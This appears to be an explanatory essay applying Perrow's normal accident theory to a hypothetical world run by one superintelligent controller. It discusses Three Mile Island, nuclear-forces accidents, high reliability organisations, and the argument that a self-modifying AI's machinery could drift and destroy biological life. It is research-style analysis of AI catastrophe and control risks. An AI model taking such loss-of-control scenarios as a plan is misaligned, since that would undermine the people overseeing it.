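# Tight coupling and interactive complexity in a world run by one system

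## Perrow's theory of accidents and the idea of a world run by one system

Normal accident theory tries to explain why some technological systems have serious accidents even when the people who build and run them take great care. The American sociologist Charles Perrow developed it after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, and set it out in full in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*. According to the theory, two properties together make such accidents inevitable. One is interactive complexity, which means that the parts of the system can affect one another in ways that nobody planned or can readily see. The other is tight coupling, which means that a change in one part unavoidably affects others, too quickly for anyone to step in.

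Perrow applied these ideas to reactors, chemical plants, ships, aircraft and missile-warning systems. They also bear on a much larger, still hypothetical case, in which a single superintelligent system, far more capable than any person or institution, makes the decisions for the whole world. Some writers on the future of artificial intelligence expect that this could happen. If such a system ran power, factories, transport and communication as one operation, the world might become the kind of system Perrow warned about. That depends a good deal on what he meant by his terms, which differs slightly from their ordinary meaning.

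### Interactive complexity

Every part of a system can fail. Perrow counts six kinds of part: design, equipment, procedures, operators, supplies and the surrounding environment. Engineers add backups, alarms and buffers to keep a failure from spreading. Perrow explains in *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia article on the theory, that the trouble starts when two or more failures, perhaps quite small, interact in a way that no one foresaw when designing the system, writing its manuals or training its operators.

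Most interactions in any system are what Perrow calls linear. One step leads to the next in the expected order or, if something breaks, people can see what will follow. If a crane's cable snaps above a boiler, for example, the operator knows the load will fall on the boiler. Complex interactions are either unintended, or intended but so rare that the staff have forgotten them, and the people in charge can't see or understand them while they are happening.

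Perrow illustrates this with a tanker, the Dauntless Colocotronis, which scraped the top of a sunken wreck on the Mississippi near New Orleans. The gash happened to be where an oil tank met the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, thinned in the heat, ran past the packing around a shaft into the engine room, evaporated there and exploded. The crew turned water hoses on the fire, which spread the oil. Nobody had designed a connection between the cargo and the engines, but the accident linked them because they were close together.

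Proximity of this sort is one of eight marks of complexity on Perrow's list. The others are common-mode connections (several parts depend on one component, so its failure disables them all), interconnected subsystems, limited substitutions, feedback loops, interacting controls, indirect information about the process, and limited understanding of it. A chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm an earlier one has a feedback loop that an assembly line lacks. The Norwegian research institute SINTEF, in *Organisational Accidents and Resilience Organisations*, points out that such loops make faults hard to diagnose. A control that holds a temperature steady can hide whatever is pushing it up, and the same loops may amplify, damp or reverse an operator's correction.

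A system does not have to be large or advanced to be interactively complex. Perrow classes the production of F-16 fighter planes as linear and universities as complex. Complexity is also a matter of degree. Linear interactions far outnumber complex ones even in the most complex systems, and engineers can often reduce the number of complex ones over time. The jet engine, for example, is more linear than the piston engine.

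### Tight coupling

Complexity explains why people fail to understand a disturbance, and coupling determines how long they have to work it out and what they can do in the meantime.

Perrow lists six marks of tight coupling. First, processing cannot wait. Reactions in a chemical plant, for example, are almost instantaneous, and nobody can put them on hold until a supervisor arrives. Second, the order of the steps is fixed. Third, there is only one way to reach the goal, whereas a loosely coupled operation has several. Fourth, there is little spare time, stock, capacity or staff. Fifth, buffers and backups exist only where designers deliberately included them. Sixth, there are few substitutes for missing supplies, equipment or people, and only those that somebody planned for.

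A university is the opposite in nearly every respect. It can find another teacher for an absent one, delay or retract a mistaken decision, and let students take courses in various orders. Much of what protects it was not designed to do so, which is the distinction the last two marks draw. People in a loosely coupled system can improvise instead of depending on what the designers thought of beforehand, as they must in a tightly coupled one. There are exceptions. At Three Mile Island, the staff kept coolant moving with two pumps that nobody had designed for the purpose. One soon failed, and the other ran for days. A loosely coupled system can also be poorly protected, because designers who expect people to improvise may leave out obvious safety devices.

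Tight coupling usually has a reason. SINTEF gives the example of just-in-time production, which saves a company the cost of holding stock but leaves it exposed when one supplier stops delivering. On an offshore oil platform, space and weight are limited, so equipment has to stand closer together than in a refinery on land, and a fire has less distance to travel.

### What "normal" means

A system accident, which Perrow also calls a normal accident, comes from the unanticipated interaction of several failures. In a component failure accident, one part fails and others may fail after it, but in a sequence the designers could anticipate. A dam that gives way and floods a valley is a component failure accident, however many people it kills.

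Part of the difference is the number of possible failures. Standard risk analysis examines how each component might fail, one at a time, and SINTEF notes that the possible combinations of three or four failures are far more numerous. A plant with 1,000 valves has 1,000 single valve failures to consider, but 499,500 pairs and about 166 million sets of three. Nearly all of those combinations would do no harm, but it is difficult to know which ones would, and no training programme can cover them all.

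Perrow calls an accident "normal" when its possibility is inherent in the system's structure, even if it rarely happens. As he puts it, "It is normal for us to die, but we only do it once." Careful people and good equipment can make such an accident rarer, but they cannot rule it out.

In Perrow's theory, a normal accident happens even though everyone has tried hard to be safe. He therefore excludes the chemical release at Bhopal, the Challenger space shuttle, Chernobyl and the Exxon Valdez oil spill, because in each case designers, managers and workers made large mistakes that they could have avoided. *Getting to Catastrophe* (Perrow, 2012), a short retrospective essay, also excludes Fukushima, because the utility had ignored warnings about earthquakes and tsunamis. The theory is hard to test by counting disasters, because most of the famous ones fall outside it and it gives no rate for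 those that remain.

A system accident does not have to be a catastrophe. Killing thousands of people at once takes further conditions, such as a large store of poison and a wind that carries it to people nearby who have had no warning. After Bhopal, the US government counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years that had the same catastrophic potential, but the other conditions were missing each time.

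### Three Mile Island, step by step

The plant's second reactor heated water in a sealed primary loop, which passed its heat to a separate secondary loop, where water boiled and drove a turbine. At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, with the reactor near full power, the pumps feeding the secondary loop stopped, probably because a small amount of water had leaked into the compressed-air lines that worked the valves of a water purifier. Water had leaked into those lines at least twice before.

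For a few seconds the automatic systems worked as their designers intended. The turbine shut down. With less heat leaving the primary loop, the water in it expanded, its pressure rose, and a relief valve opened on top of the pressurizer, the tank that regulates pressure in the loop. Eight seconds in, control rods dropped into the core and stopped the chain reaction. The core still needed cooling, because radioactive decay was producing about 6 percent as much heat as before. Emergency pumps started, to replace the missing feedwater, but valves on both of their lines were shut. No operator noticed for eight minutes, and a maintenance tag covered one of the two lights that would have shown that the valves were shut.

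By then the relief valve had also failed, which was worse. It should have closed after thirteen seconds, when the pressure had fallen far enough, but it stuck open. A light in the control room indicated that it had closed. The plant had installed the light after an earlier failure of the same valve, but Perrow (1981) explains in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* that it registered the signal sent to the valve, not the valve's position. The operators therefore believed the valve had closed when it had only been sent the signal to close.

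Cooling water was escaping from the reactor, but the operators had good reason to think it wasn't. No instrument measured the water level around the core. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* explains that they judged it from the level in the pressurizer, assuming that if the pressurizer had enough water, the core did too. But steam forming in the reactor pushed water up into the pressurizer, so the level there rose as the core lost coolant. The operators had been trained never to let the pressurizer fill completely, because they would then lose control of the pressure. They therefore cut back the emergency cooling water, which would have been correct if the core had held as much water as they thought.

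The crew had clues to the leak. The drain pipe behind the relief valve was far too hot, but the valve had leaked for weeks, so they expected a hot pipe. About a hundred alarms went off within minutes, too many to be of use, and at one point the computer printout of plant data ran an hour and a half late. The operators didn't stop the leak until 6:22, when they shut a backup valve two hours and 22 minutes after the relief valve had opened. By then more than a third of the coolant had gone. Over half of the core melted, though the small release of radioactivity had no detectable effect on anyone's health.

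Perrow counts four failures here: the feedwater fault, the closed emergency valves, the stuck relief valve and the misleading light. The plant could easily have handled any one of them alone. Together they left the operators unable to understand what was happening, and the reactor's design gave them very little time to work it out. Its steam generators could boil dry in two or three minutes, compared with 15 or 30 in other manufacturers' designs. Babcock and Wilcox, the builder, blamed the operators, and people still dispute whether anyone could have prevented the accident.

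Perrow also found the confusion of a command with its result outside reactors, at NORAD, which watches for missile attacks on North America. Its equipment constantly sent test messages in the same format as a real attack warning, with the number of missiles set to zero. A 46-cent chip failed, and some of the zeros became twos. NORAD's staff knew what message they had ordered, but had no monitor showing what was actually sent. They recognised the alarm as false within three minutes because the satellites and radars, which did not depend on that chip, had picked up no launches.

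### The chart

Perrow placed a few dozen kinds of system on a chart, with interactions running from linear to complex along one axis and coupling from loose to tight along the other. One example from each cell:

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dam | Nuclear plant |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly-line production | University |

A failing dam is easy to understand but may be impossible to stop. On an assembly line, a breakdown in the middle does not interact unexpectedly with a fault near the end, and parts can pile up while someone repairs it. A university constantly produces surprises, and even values them, but it has the time and spare people to absorb them. Of these four systems, only the nuclear plant combines unexpected interactions with little time to respond. Perrow puts chemical plants, space missions and nuclear weapons accidents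 in the same category.

Systems that are both complex and tightly coupled are also hard to manage. Tight coupling requires central control, because events move fast and only the people at the top can see the whole system. But the people close to an odd combination of small faults are the only ones likely to understand it, so complexity requires local discretion. Perrow thought it difficult, perhaps impossible, for one organisation to have both.

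Perrow's chart has no numbers on either axis, and people can disagree about where a system belongs on it. SINTEF discusses the offshore platform Snorre A, where the staff planning work on a well did not think the operation particularly complex or dangerous. The well then blew out, and the crew had to infer what was happening below them from vague symptoms. A system's position can also change. Air traffic control became more loosely coupled once separation rules and narrow routes kept aircraft apart. A position on the chart therefore describes how people have built and run a system at a given time, and this would also be true of a world under one controller.

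### Singletons and the integrated controller

A world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level is usually called a singleton, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who defines it in *What is a Singleton?* (2005). This agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it has effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, or even a moral code that spread everywhere and enforced itself. Any of these could solve global coordination problems, for instance by stopping an arms race.

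Palladium's *God Hates Singletons* argues that a singleton could not last, because any agent large enough to rule the world would split into competing parts. The question about accidents presupposes a singleton, specifically an integrated controller, which is one superintelligent system that runs energy, production, transport, communication and security as one connected operation. This assumes much more than Bostrom's definition, which concerns who has the final say and does not specify how the power grid connects to the ports.

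"Integration" can mean at least three things here: a single decision-maker; shared infrastructure, where different activities rely on the same equipment, networks or software; or fast, dense links between sectors, so that what happens in one reaches the others at once. A world that is integrated in one of these senses is not necessarily integrated in the others, though people easily assume it is.

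A world with one decision-maker does not have to be tightly coupled or interactively complex. Bostrom writes that a singleton "need not be monolithic". It might contain a great variety of independent agents with their own goals, and a superintelligent singleton might only enforce a few background conditions, almost unnoticed in daily life. Regions under such a singleton could grow their own food and generate their own power, with weeks of buffer stock between them.

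Fast, dense links can also exist without a single decision-maker. The financial system of 2008 had thousands of firms, many regulators and nobody in charge of the whole. Perrow observes that its tight coupling still let one failure cause the next, but he does not count the crisis as a normal accident because there had been many warnings for years. Competing manufacturers with no common owner may also share infrastructure, such as a railway line that carries their goods. If each keeps a full warehouse, a blocked line does not stop any of them for some time.

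Perrow's theory can be applied to a whole world only by inference, but on his terms each kind of integration has a different effect. Shared infrastructure is a common-mode connection, which adds complexity. Fast, dense links tighten coupling, and may also add complexity if they create feedback loops. A single decision-maker is on neither of his lists, but it does remove some protections that now exist between states. Bostrom notes that when one country adopts a ruinous economic system, its people can emigrate, its rivals can overtake it, and better ideas can filter in from abroad. None of these protections would operate in a bad singleton. Bostrom is concerned with bad government rather than technical accidents, but the protections resemble the fortuitous substitutes and buffers that Perrow found in loosely coupled systems.

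Historically, the three have also tended to arrive together. Perrow contrasts the giant, centralised textile mills of nineteenth-century New England, which were efficient but vulnerable to fires, floods and downturns, with the many small firms around Philadelphia, whose workers moved to another mill when orders ran out. He treats the concentration of power and the tightening of systems as linked themes. This is evidence about what owners tended to do under commercial pressure, and it does not show that a single owner has to do the same.

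Information and disturbances can travel through separate links. Eighteen months before Three Mile Island, the same kind of relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there also cut back the cooling water. Their reactor was running at about 9 percent of capacity, and they found the fault in time. An engineer at Babcock and Wilcox wrote a warning, which circulated within the company but never reached the operators in Pennsylvania. Perrow attributes this to tight coupling inside each plant and loose coupling across the industry, and writes that "loose coupling muffles warnings". He doubted that wiring every plant, laboratory and regulator together would help, since the signals would overwhelm them all. A superintelligent controller might be able to handle the signals, in which case it could in principle have dense information links between sectors that remain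 physically quite separate.

Perrow wrote his theory about systems that humans design, build and run, and some of the failures it describes come from human behavior. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose study of nuclear weapons accidents Perrow treated as an extension of the theory, traced many failures to limited rationality and to rival groups protecting their own interests. One machine in charge of everything might have less of both problems. But putting a machine in command would not have moved the tanker's pump room away from its engine room or kept the relief valve from sticking open.

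## The case that such a world would have unavoidable accidents

Anyone who wants to argue that a world under one controller would have unavoidable accidents has to add premises of their own to Perrow's theory. Perrow supplies the first four:

1. Every part of a system fails from time to time.
2. In an interactively complex system, some combinations of small failures have effects that nobody foresaw, and there are too many combinations to check.
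3. In a tightly coupled system, those effects spread before anyone can understand and stop them.
4. Safety devices do not solve the problem, because they are parts too. They can fail, and they interact with everything else.

The sociologist John Downer (2010), in *Anatomy of a Disaster*, adds a premise about testing:

5. Tests cannot reveal every flaw, because each test depends on assumptions about what matters, and some of those may be false.

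Extending the argument to an integrated controller takes three more:

6. A world that one controller ran as a single operation would be both interactively complex and tightly coupled.
7. The controller, however capable, could not foresee every dangerous interaction or react to all of them in time.
8. This would stay true for so long that even a small yearly risk would add up to near certainty.

It follows that such a world would sooner or later have a system accident that no effort could have prevented.

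In 1981 Perrow wrote that normal accidents "cannot be prevented" and that "the complexity of systems outruns all controls". The second phrase is about human controls, and applying it to a superintelligent system is the largest leap in the argument. Intelligence may not remove some limits on prediction, but it is unclear whether those limits apply to the interactions that would matter here. Having one controller also does not by itself make the world tightly coupled, since the controller could leave regions physically separate. The researcher David Manheim has described conditions under which a world grows more fragile as it develops, and a world with a single controller might or might not meet them.

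If all eight premises hold, the accident could be larger than any that Perrow studied. When a chemical plant has an accident, fire brigades, hospitals and other plants outside it are still working and can help. In a tightly connected world, much less would remain outside the accident to help. But Perrow's distinction between accidents and catastrophes still applies, so the unpreventable accident might be as small as a two-day shortage of one medicine.

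### Safety devices as causes of accidents

Perrow thought that adding another alarm or backup, the obvious response to an unforeseen interaction, could create new types of accident, because each device adds to the complexity that caused the problem. At Chernobyl, tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown.

The Fermi reactor in Michigan is a simpler example. As the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Meltdown Proof* recounts, its builders lined a cone-shaped guide for the coolant with zirconium, to protect against a meltdown if the coolant stopped flowing completely. In 1966 the lining blocked the flow of coolant and caused a partial meltdown. There had been some warning that summer, when workers measured coolant temperatures nearly 50 percent too high at some of the fuel assemblies. Engineers later worked out that a complete loss of flow was impossible, which meant the lining was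 unnecessary, and they restarted the reactor without it.

Scott Sagan looked for such cases in the US nuclear forces in his 1993 book *The Limits of Safety*. This was a hard test for the theory, because few organisations have had more money, discipline or reason to avoid a mistake. One of his cases began on 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, when a guard at the air base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, apparently a bear. He raised an alarm that put other bases on alert for Soviet intruders. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, according to Racket's *The Duluth, Minnesota Bear That Could've Started Nuclear War*, someone had wired the alarm wrongly, and it gave the signal for fighters with nuclear weapons to take off. Officers stopped them in time.

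Backups can also be less independent than they look. In 1961 Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bombers, lost all its lines to the warning centre at NORAD at once. The lines were supposed to follow separate routes, but the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation records that they all ran through one relay station in Colorado, where a motor had overheated. Bomber crews started their engines and waited for orders. A B-52 already flying near Greenland then radioed the radar station there and reported that there had been no attack.

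Sagan returned to backups in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), where he warned that adding guards at nuclear sites after the attacks of 11 September 2001 could make the sites less secure. He gave three reasons: each new guard might be the insider who lets an attacker in, which is a common-mode error; guards may shirk because they rely on one another; and people who feel well protected may take more risks. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan simulated a simplified guard force and found support for two of the three, including common-mode error.

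A machine might not share the human habits of shirking and overconfidence. But common-mode error would probably get worse under an integrated controller, since every backup in the world would depend on the same decision-maker.

Other parts of Sagan's evidence apply less well to a single machine, because they come from bureaucratic confusion that it might avoid. For example, the United States test-fired an Atlas missile over the Pacific in the middle of the 1962 crisis, according to a discussion of his book on the nuclear policy blog Arms Control Wonk (2010).

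The nuclear forces never had an accidental nuclear explosion. Sagan concluded that their safety record was worse than people knew, but better than anyone could reasonably have expected. In a passage that Milan quotes in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, he wrote that the problems "reflect the inherent limits of organizational safety", rather than incompetence. That supports Perrow's view of how often dangerous surprises occur, but it is weaker evidence that one of them must eventually end in disaster.

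### Errors that tests do not reveal

Perrow's accidents require several failures at once, but Downer describes accidents that can result from one false belief. He calls them epistemic accidents, meaning accidents that happen because a technical assumption proves wrong even though people had good reasons to hold it.

His main example is Aloha Airlines Flight 243. On 28 April 1988 a Boeing 737 was flying between two Hawaiian islands at 24,000 feet when an 18-foot strip of its fuselage tore away. A flight attendant died and 65 people were hurt, but the pilots managed to land.

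Boeing had designed the fuselage to prevent this. Metal straps divided the skin into panels ten inches square, so that a tear would stop at the edge of a panel and let the air out gently. For extra safety, the design allowed for cracks of up to 40 inches, across two panels. The engineers believed a broken engine blade would do the worst damage, so they drove two 15-inch blades through a pressurised section of fuselage. The skin flapped open as planned. They also pressurised and depressurised half a fuselage 150,000 times, twice as many as they expected in an aircraft's working life, and no major cracks appeared.

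The Aloha fuselage failed differently, when tiny cracks around a row of rivets suddenly joined into one more than 40 inches long. Engineers knew about such cracks, but thought they grew slowly enough for inspectors to find them first. They also believed that the number of pressurisations determined how fast a fuselage wore out, so they tested the effect of repeated pressurisation on a new, properly bonded fuselage in a dry laboratory. The Aloha aircraft was 19 years old, and salt water had seeped through the faulty bonding between its metal sheets and corroded them. To catch this beforehand, Boeing would have had to test hundreds of aircraft for decades, with every combination of climate and manufacturing fault.

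Perrow's accidents come from freak combinations of failures, which are unlikely to happen twice. An epistemic accident comes from a false assumption that affects every machine that depends on it, so it will probably recur until someone finds the cause. In 1954, metal fatigue destroyed a second Comet airliner within four months of the first because investigators could not explain the first crash. Epistemic accidents are also more likely in new kinds of system, and engineers learn more from them than from Perrow's. Aircraft are now very reliable partly because the industry has had so many epistemic accidents to learn from. The head of the US aviation regulator told Congress in 1980 that understanding aircraft was a process of fifty, sixty or seventy years.

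Downer does not discuss a world under one controller, but his reasoning suggests that such a world would be unusually exposed. It would be about as new as a system can be. Its designers could test it only in simulations or small regions, so they would have to assume that the whole world behaves the same way. If the controller built all its ports or power stations to one design, a single false assumption would affect all of them.

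Some control systems become less accurate when nothing goes wrong. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) describes a fault called bursting. An adaptive controller uses readings from a machine to keep adjusting its mathematical model of that machine. During a long calm period, the readings contain too little information to keep the model accurate, so its values slowly drift until the machine starts to oscillate. The oscillation supplies the missing information, the model corrects itself, and the oscillation stops. Designers could not predict bursting because it happened only when the controller was running a real plant. Engineers have since found ways to reduce it, but some of these need a more complex controller, which brings new problems.

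Downer accepts that others may explain the Aloha accident differently. Investigators blamed the airline's maintenance programme, though the airline disputed this. He argues that epistemic accidents must exist in any case, because some accidents come from false beliefs and no technical knowledge is certain. This is hard to deny, but it doesn't show how often they happen. In his later book *Rational Accidents*, Downer argues that the near-perfect reliability people demand of dangerous technologies ought to be impossible. Yet he also treats civil aviation as a remarkable achievement, which any theoretical limits on reliability did not prevent.

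### Earlier applications to AI

Writers who have applied Perrow's theory to AI have mostly had many competing systems in mind. Maas (2018), in *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'*, argued that even the narrow AI of the time met Perrow's conditions. Commercial software had 15 to 50 errors per thousand lines of code, neural networks were opaque, and networked systems could act too fast for people to stop them. Operators might not recognise near misses, so they would get few warnings. Maas shared Perrow's doubts about safety devices, because monitoring software can fail unnoticed and can make people trust a machine too much. He cited the Patriot air-defence batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003.

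Maas expected the worst problems where AI systems compete, as in war, because rivals sacrifice safety for speed and their machines can provoke one another. A single controller would not be under this pressure. But Maas also recommended using a variety of AI designs so that one flaw could not disable them all, and a world with one controller would lose that protection.

In *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023) placed AI on Perrow's chart as complex but not yet tightly coupled, since few systems fed the output of one model directly into another. They expected this to change as people connected models to cars, credit cards and each other. To keep the coupling loose, they suggested that a language model in a car should ask the driver to confirm an action before carrying it out. They wrote this before it became common to run teams of AI agents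 with access to outside tools.

They also added two risk factors to Perrow's. The first is availability, because almost anyone can get hold of an AI model, unlike a nuclear reactor. A singleton could prevent such wide access. The second is incompleteness, because a model works only up to a certain accuracy and may fail on data unlike its training data. This would be a serious problem for a controller that was changing the world, because the more it changed the world, the less the present would resemble the data it was trained on.

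More recently, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) dispute the idea that disasters are unforeseeable. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, they call it a misconception that events such as Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, Bhopal, Challenger and Fukushima are freak accidents. They argue that people knew about the hazards but, for organisational, political and economic reasons, did not act on them.

Three Mile Island, at least, gives this view some support. Michelson, an engineer at a utility considering buying a similar reactor, had described the course of the accident in a memo, including the operators' mistake of cutting back the cooling water. The nuclear regulator received the memo in November 1977, and the reactor's builder received it the following April. The builder took nine months to reply that it had already considered these matters, and the accident happened two months after that.

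Perrow knew about the memo and drew a different conclusion. The regulator received about 2,000 reports of safety-related events from nuclear plants every year and had no reasonable system for analysing them. In his view, people cannot tell which warnings matter until after the accident.

If Kroll and colleagues are right, a controller that did not care about profit, deadlines or office politics could avoid most disasters by acting on what is already known. If Perrow is right, it would first have to pick out the few important warnings from thousands of harmless ones, which is much harder. Past disasters will not easily settle the question, because people disagree about how to classify some of them. In 2011 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists presented Fukushima as the sort of unpredictable disaster that complex, tightly coupled systems produce, but Perrow later excluded it from his theory.

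Kroll and colleagues support the pessimistic argument in one respect. They argue that a single large AI model merely combines a vast number of components, inputs and human decisions into one component. A controller of this kind could therefore still have parts that interact badly. They add that accidents can happen even when every component does what its designers specified. They would probably object to this use of their work, since they think speculation about future AI distracts from the risks of real systems.

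### The claim that no system could have enough control

A more radical argument does not rely on Perrow's two conditions. It is a theory called substrate needs convergence, which derives from the philosopher Forrest Landry. Will Petillo summarises it in *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, but takes no position on whether it is true.

According to the theory, no system can sense, model or control its surroundings completely, so a superintelligent system that repairs, upgrades and copies its own machinery will cause effects it did not foresee. Some of the altered parts will happen to behave in ways that help them survive and multiply. Over time, natural selection will favour these parts over those that still serve the system's original goals, much as it favours cancer cells that escape the immune system. The machinery will keep expanding, and because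 it needs conditions that are deadly to living things, such as the heat and chemicals used to make computer chips, it will eventually destroy all biological life, whatever the system's original goals were.

This would be a gradual drift rather than a sudden accident, but the argument depends on a similar claim, that holding back this selection would take more control than any system of any type can have. Petillo stresses that a more intelligent system would come no closer to having enough control, because it would also have more components, which could interact in more ways.

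He illustrates the idea with two physical examples. The pressure of a gas in a closed container is easy to predict, because the random movements of its atoms average out. The paths of three bodies that orbit one another are much harder to predict, because any small error in the starting measurements grows exponentially. If the world is more like the three bodies, the controller's predictions will soon be useless. Control may still be possible, though, because a controller can keep measuring and correcting as it goes. Engineers keep the James Webb Space Telescope on an unstable orbit this way, firing its thrusters briefly every few weeks.

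Readers who replied to the post agreed that this premise was the crux. One of them accepted that some errors are nearly inevitable, but saw no reason why they should build up until the whole system fails. People already run some complicated systems with very low failure rates. A superintelligent system could reserve some of its capacity for backups and safety, so that errors cancelled out instead of compounding. Designing such protections takes intelligence, so a more intelligent system should be better at it.

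Supporters of the theory answered that backups work well in aircraft because the software does not constantly change, whereas a superintelligent system would keep learning. They also argued that control fails wherever nobody thought to look, citing the panel that blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 over Oregon in January 2024. That example gives them little support, because Downer, who is more willing than most to call accidents unavoidable, describes the failure as simple and preventable in *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*.

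Another reader objected that the theory needs either infinite time or an incompetent superintelligence. Petillo replied that it does not assume infinite time, and that the system would fail because the task is impossible, not because it had used its resources badly. The conclusion does not follow without that impossibility, but Petillo says that proving it is beyond the scope of his post. When a reader asked for a link to the proof, a supporter did not provide one, and answered that people would have to understand the premises before the formal reasoning was worth going through.

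### How the risk adds up

Even the critics accept that some errors would remain. Whether this makes a serious accident inevitable depends on how the risk changes over time.

Suppose the chance of an accident is 1 in 10,000 every year. The chance of getting through 10,000 years without one is 0.9999 multiplied by itself 10,000 times, or about 37 percent, so the chance of at least one accident is about 63 percent. That chance approaches 100 percent as the years go on.

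Now suppose that the risk starts at the same level but halves every century. If it falls smoothly, the yearly risks over all future time add up to about 0.0144, so the chance that an accident ever happens is about 1.4 percent. If the risk instead stays level within each century and then drops by half, the chance is about 2 percent.

The risk might also fall more slowly, for example to half its starting level after one century, a third after two and a quarter after three.

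| Yearly risk, starting at 1 in 10,000 | Chance of an accident within 100 years | Within 1,000 years | Within 10,000 years | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays constant | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% | 100% |
| Halves every century | 0.7% | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Falls to a half, a third, a quarter and so on | 0.7% | 2.4% | 4.5% | 100% |

An accident is certain in the long run only if the yearly risks add up to infinity. They do if the risk never falls below some fixed level above zero. They also do in the bottom row of the table, but there the chance of an accident would take about 10³² years to reach 50 percent. An accident can therefore be inevitable in the long run and still almost certainly not happen while the Earth exists.

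The starting figure of 1 in 10,000 is only an illustration, and Perrow's theory does not supply a better one. In 1981 Perrow forecast about sixteen more serious accidents or near accidents at American nuclear plants in the next five years, or one for every 25 years of reactor operation. But he seems to have based this on how many had happened before, not on complexity or coupling. In 1984 he expected a major nuclear disaster within ten years. Chernobyl followed in 1986, though he did not consider it a normal accident.

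For ordinary technology, the long run may not matter. Williams and Yampolskiy quote Shrivastava and colleagues, who conclude that "inevitability is immaterial for practical purposes" because people may stop using a system long before an accident would be expected. A nuclear plant, for example, closes after some decades. A singleton might last as long as there is anyone to govern, so a small risk would have far more time to add up, but the controller would also have far more time to reduce it.

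How far the risk could fall might depend on how much the controller kept changing the way it ran the world. Airlines became safe by using similar aircraft for decades and correcting each false assumption as they found it. A controller that settled on one way of running the world could perhaps do the same. If it kept redesigning the world, it would keep making new, untested assumptions, and its yearly risk might never fall below a certain level.

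## The case that a capable enough controller could prevent them

The pessimistic argument depends on the premise that no controller, however capable, could foresee every dangerous interaction or stop the ones it missed. Doubters can point to organisations that run dangerous, fast-moving operations with very few accidents. In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts of the University of California, Berkeley, observed how such organisations worked. Their findings became the basis of high reliability theory, the view that suitable organisation can keep hazardous systems nearly free of accidents. If people can do this, a superintelligent controller might do it better.

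### Aircraft carriers

The Berkeley group studied air traffic control, a California electricity grid and flight operations on US Navy aircraft carriers. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, considered the carriers the most extreme of these. Jets take off and land on one short, moving deck, close to fuel and live bombs. Many of the crew are about twenty years old, and almost all of them leave within about forty months. No two ships are quite alike, and nobody knows every task that safe flying depends on.

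A jet landing on an aircraft carrier hooks a cable that stops it. Crews set the engines that brake the cables by hand, according to the aircraft's weight. Setting an engine for too heavy an aircraft can pull the hook out of the jet, and setting it for too light an aircraft can let the jet roll off the deck into the sea. By April 1987, aircraft had made 250,000 of these landings on the carrier Enterprise. The landings took about a million settings, and there was no record of a wrong setting causing the loss of an aircraft. Experienced sailors thought the entire fleet had made six or seven serious errors of this kind in twenty years.

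Rochlin and colleagues credit several practices. Up to a dozen people around the ship listen while the crews set the engines, and they react at once to any departure from routine. Each engine has its own team in its own compartment, so one team's mistake does not affect the others. Even the most junior sailor on deck has a duty to stop flights on seeing a danger, without asking anyone, and will not be punished for being wrong. Training is continuous, and when the Navy cut one carrier's preparation by two weeks to save money, the risks were visibly higher.

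Constant staff turnover also helps, though one might expect it to be a weakness. New officers question the routine and long-serving petty officers defend it, so people keep re-examining procedures they might otherwise take for granted.

The psychologist Karl Weick and his colleagues later reduced such findings to five habits. *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) summarises them for computer scientists. Reliable organisations study every near miss, and if nothing goes wrong for a while, they suspect they are not looking hard enough. They keep several explanations of an event in play. A few people always have a detailed grasp of the whole operation. Teams practise improvising, and whoever has the relevant expertise can make the decision. Dietterich wanted AI systems to adopt these habits, for instance by monitoring their own behaviour for anomalies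 and by combining varied models in case one contained a critical error.

Some of this would be easy for a superintelligent controller, which would not get bored or lose its experienced staff every few years. Variety would be harder. On an aircraft carrier, the person who catches a mistake often has different training and a different job from the person who made it. A single controller would have to create such differences deliberately, perhaps by training some of its checking systems on separate data.

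### Perrow's and Sagan's replies

In a passage from *The Limits of Safety* quoted in the essay *High reliability organizations*, Sagan described these researchers as holding the "much more plausible belief" that well-designed organisations can make up for human weaknesses, rather than believing that people are perfectly rational. He objected that the remedies have weaknesses too. Backups can fail together, as they did on the bomber command's telephone lines, and groups inside an organisation protect their own interests.

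Perrow agreed, and in the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents* he wrote that he should have given these points more weight. Risky systems involve a lot of uncertainty, so the people who run them often have unclear goals and learn the wrong lessons from experience. He also complained that safety management researchers rarely ask how much efficiency should matter in a risky system, or who has the power to demand it.

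His own research on air traffic controllers had misled him on this. He had interviewed them assuming that safety was their main concern, and they answered accordingly. The writer William Langewiesche did not assume this, and found that they judged themselves mainly by how well they used the landing slots, with safety as a limit they worked within.

A single controller would have no rival departments, but it would still have goals besides safety. Few people would want to live in a world without fuel transport or chemical plants, even though it would have fewer accidents.

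*Organizing for Reliability* points out that the original carrier studies looked at subunits, such as flight operations, which may not represent the whole organisation. A carrier also has to navigate, handle weapons, and house and feed about six thousand people. Good results in flight operations are therefore weak evidence about a whole ship, and even weaker evidence about a world run by one system.

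### Accidents as failures of control

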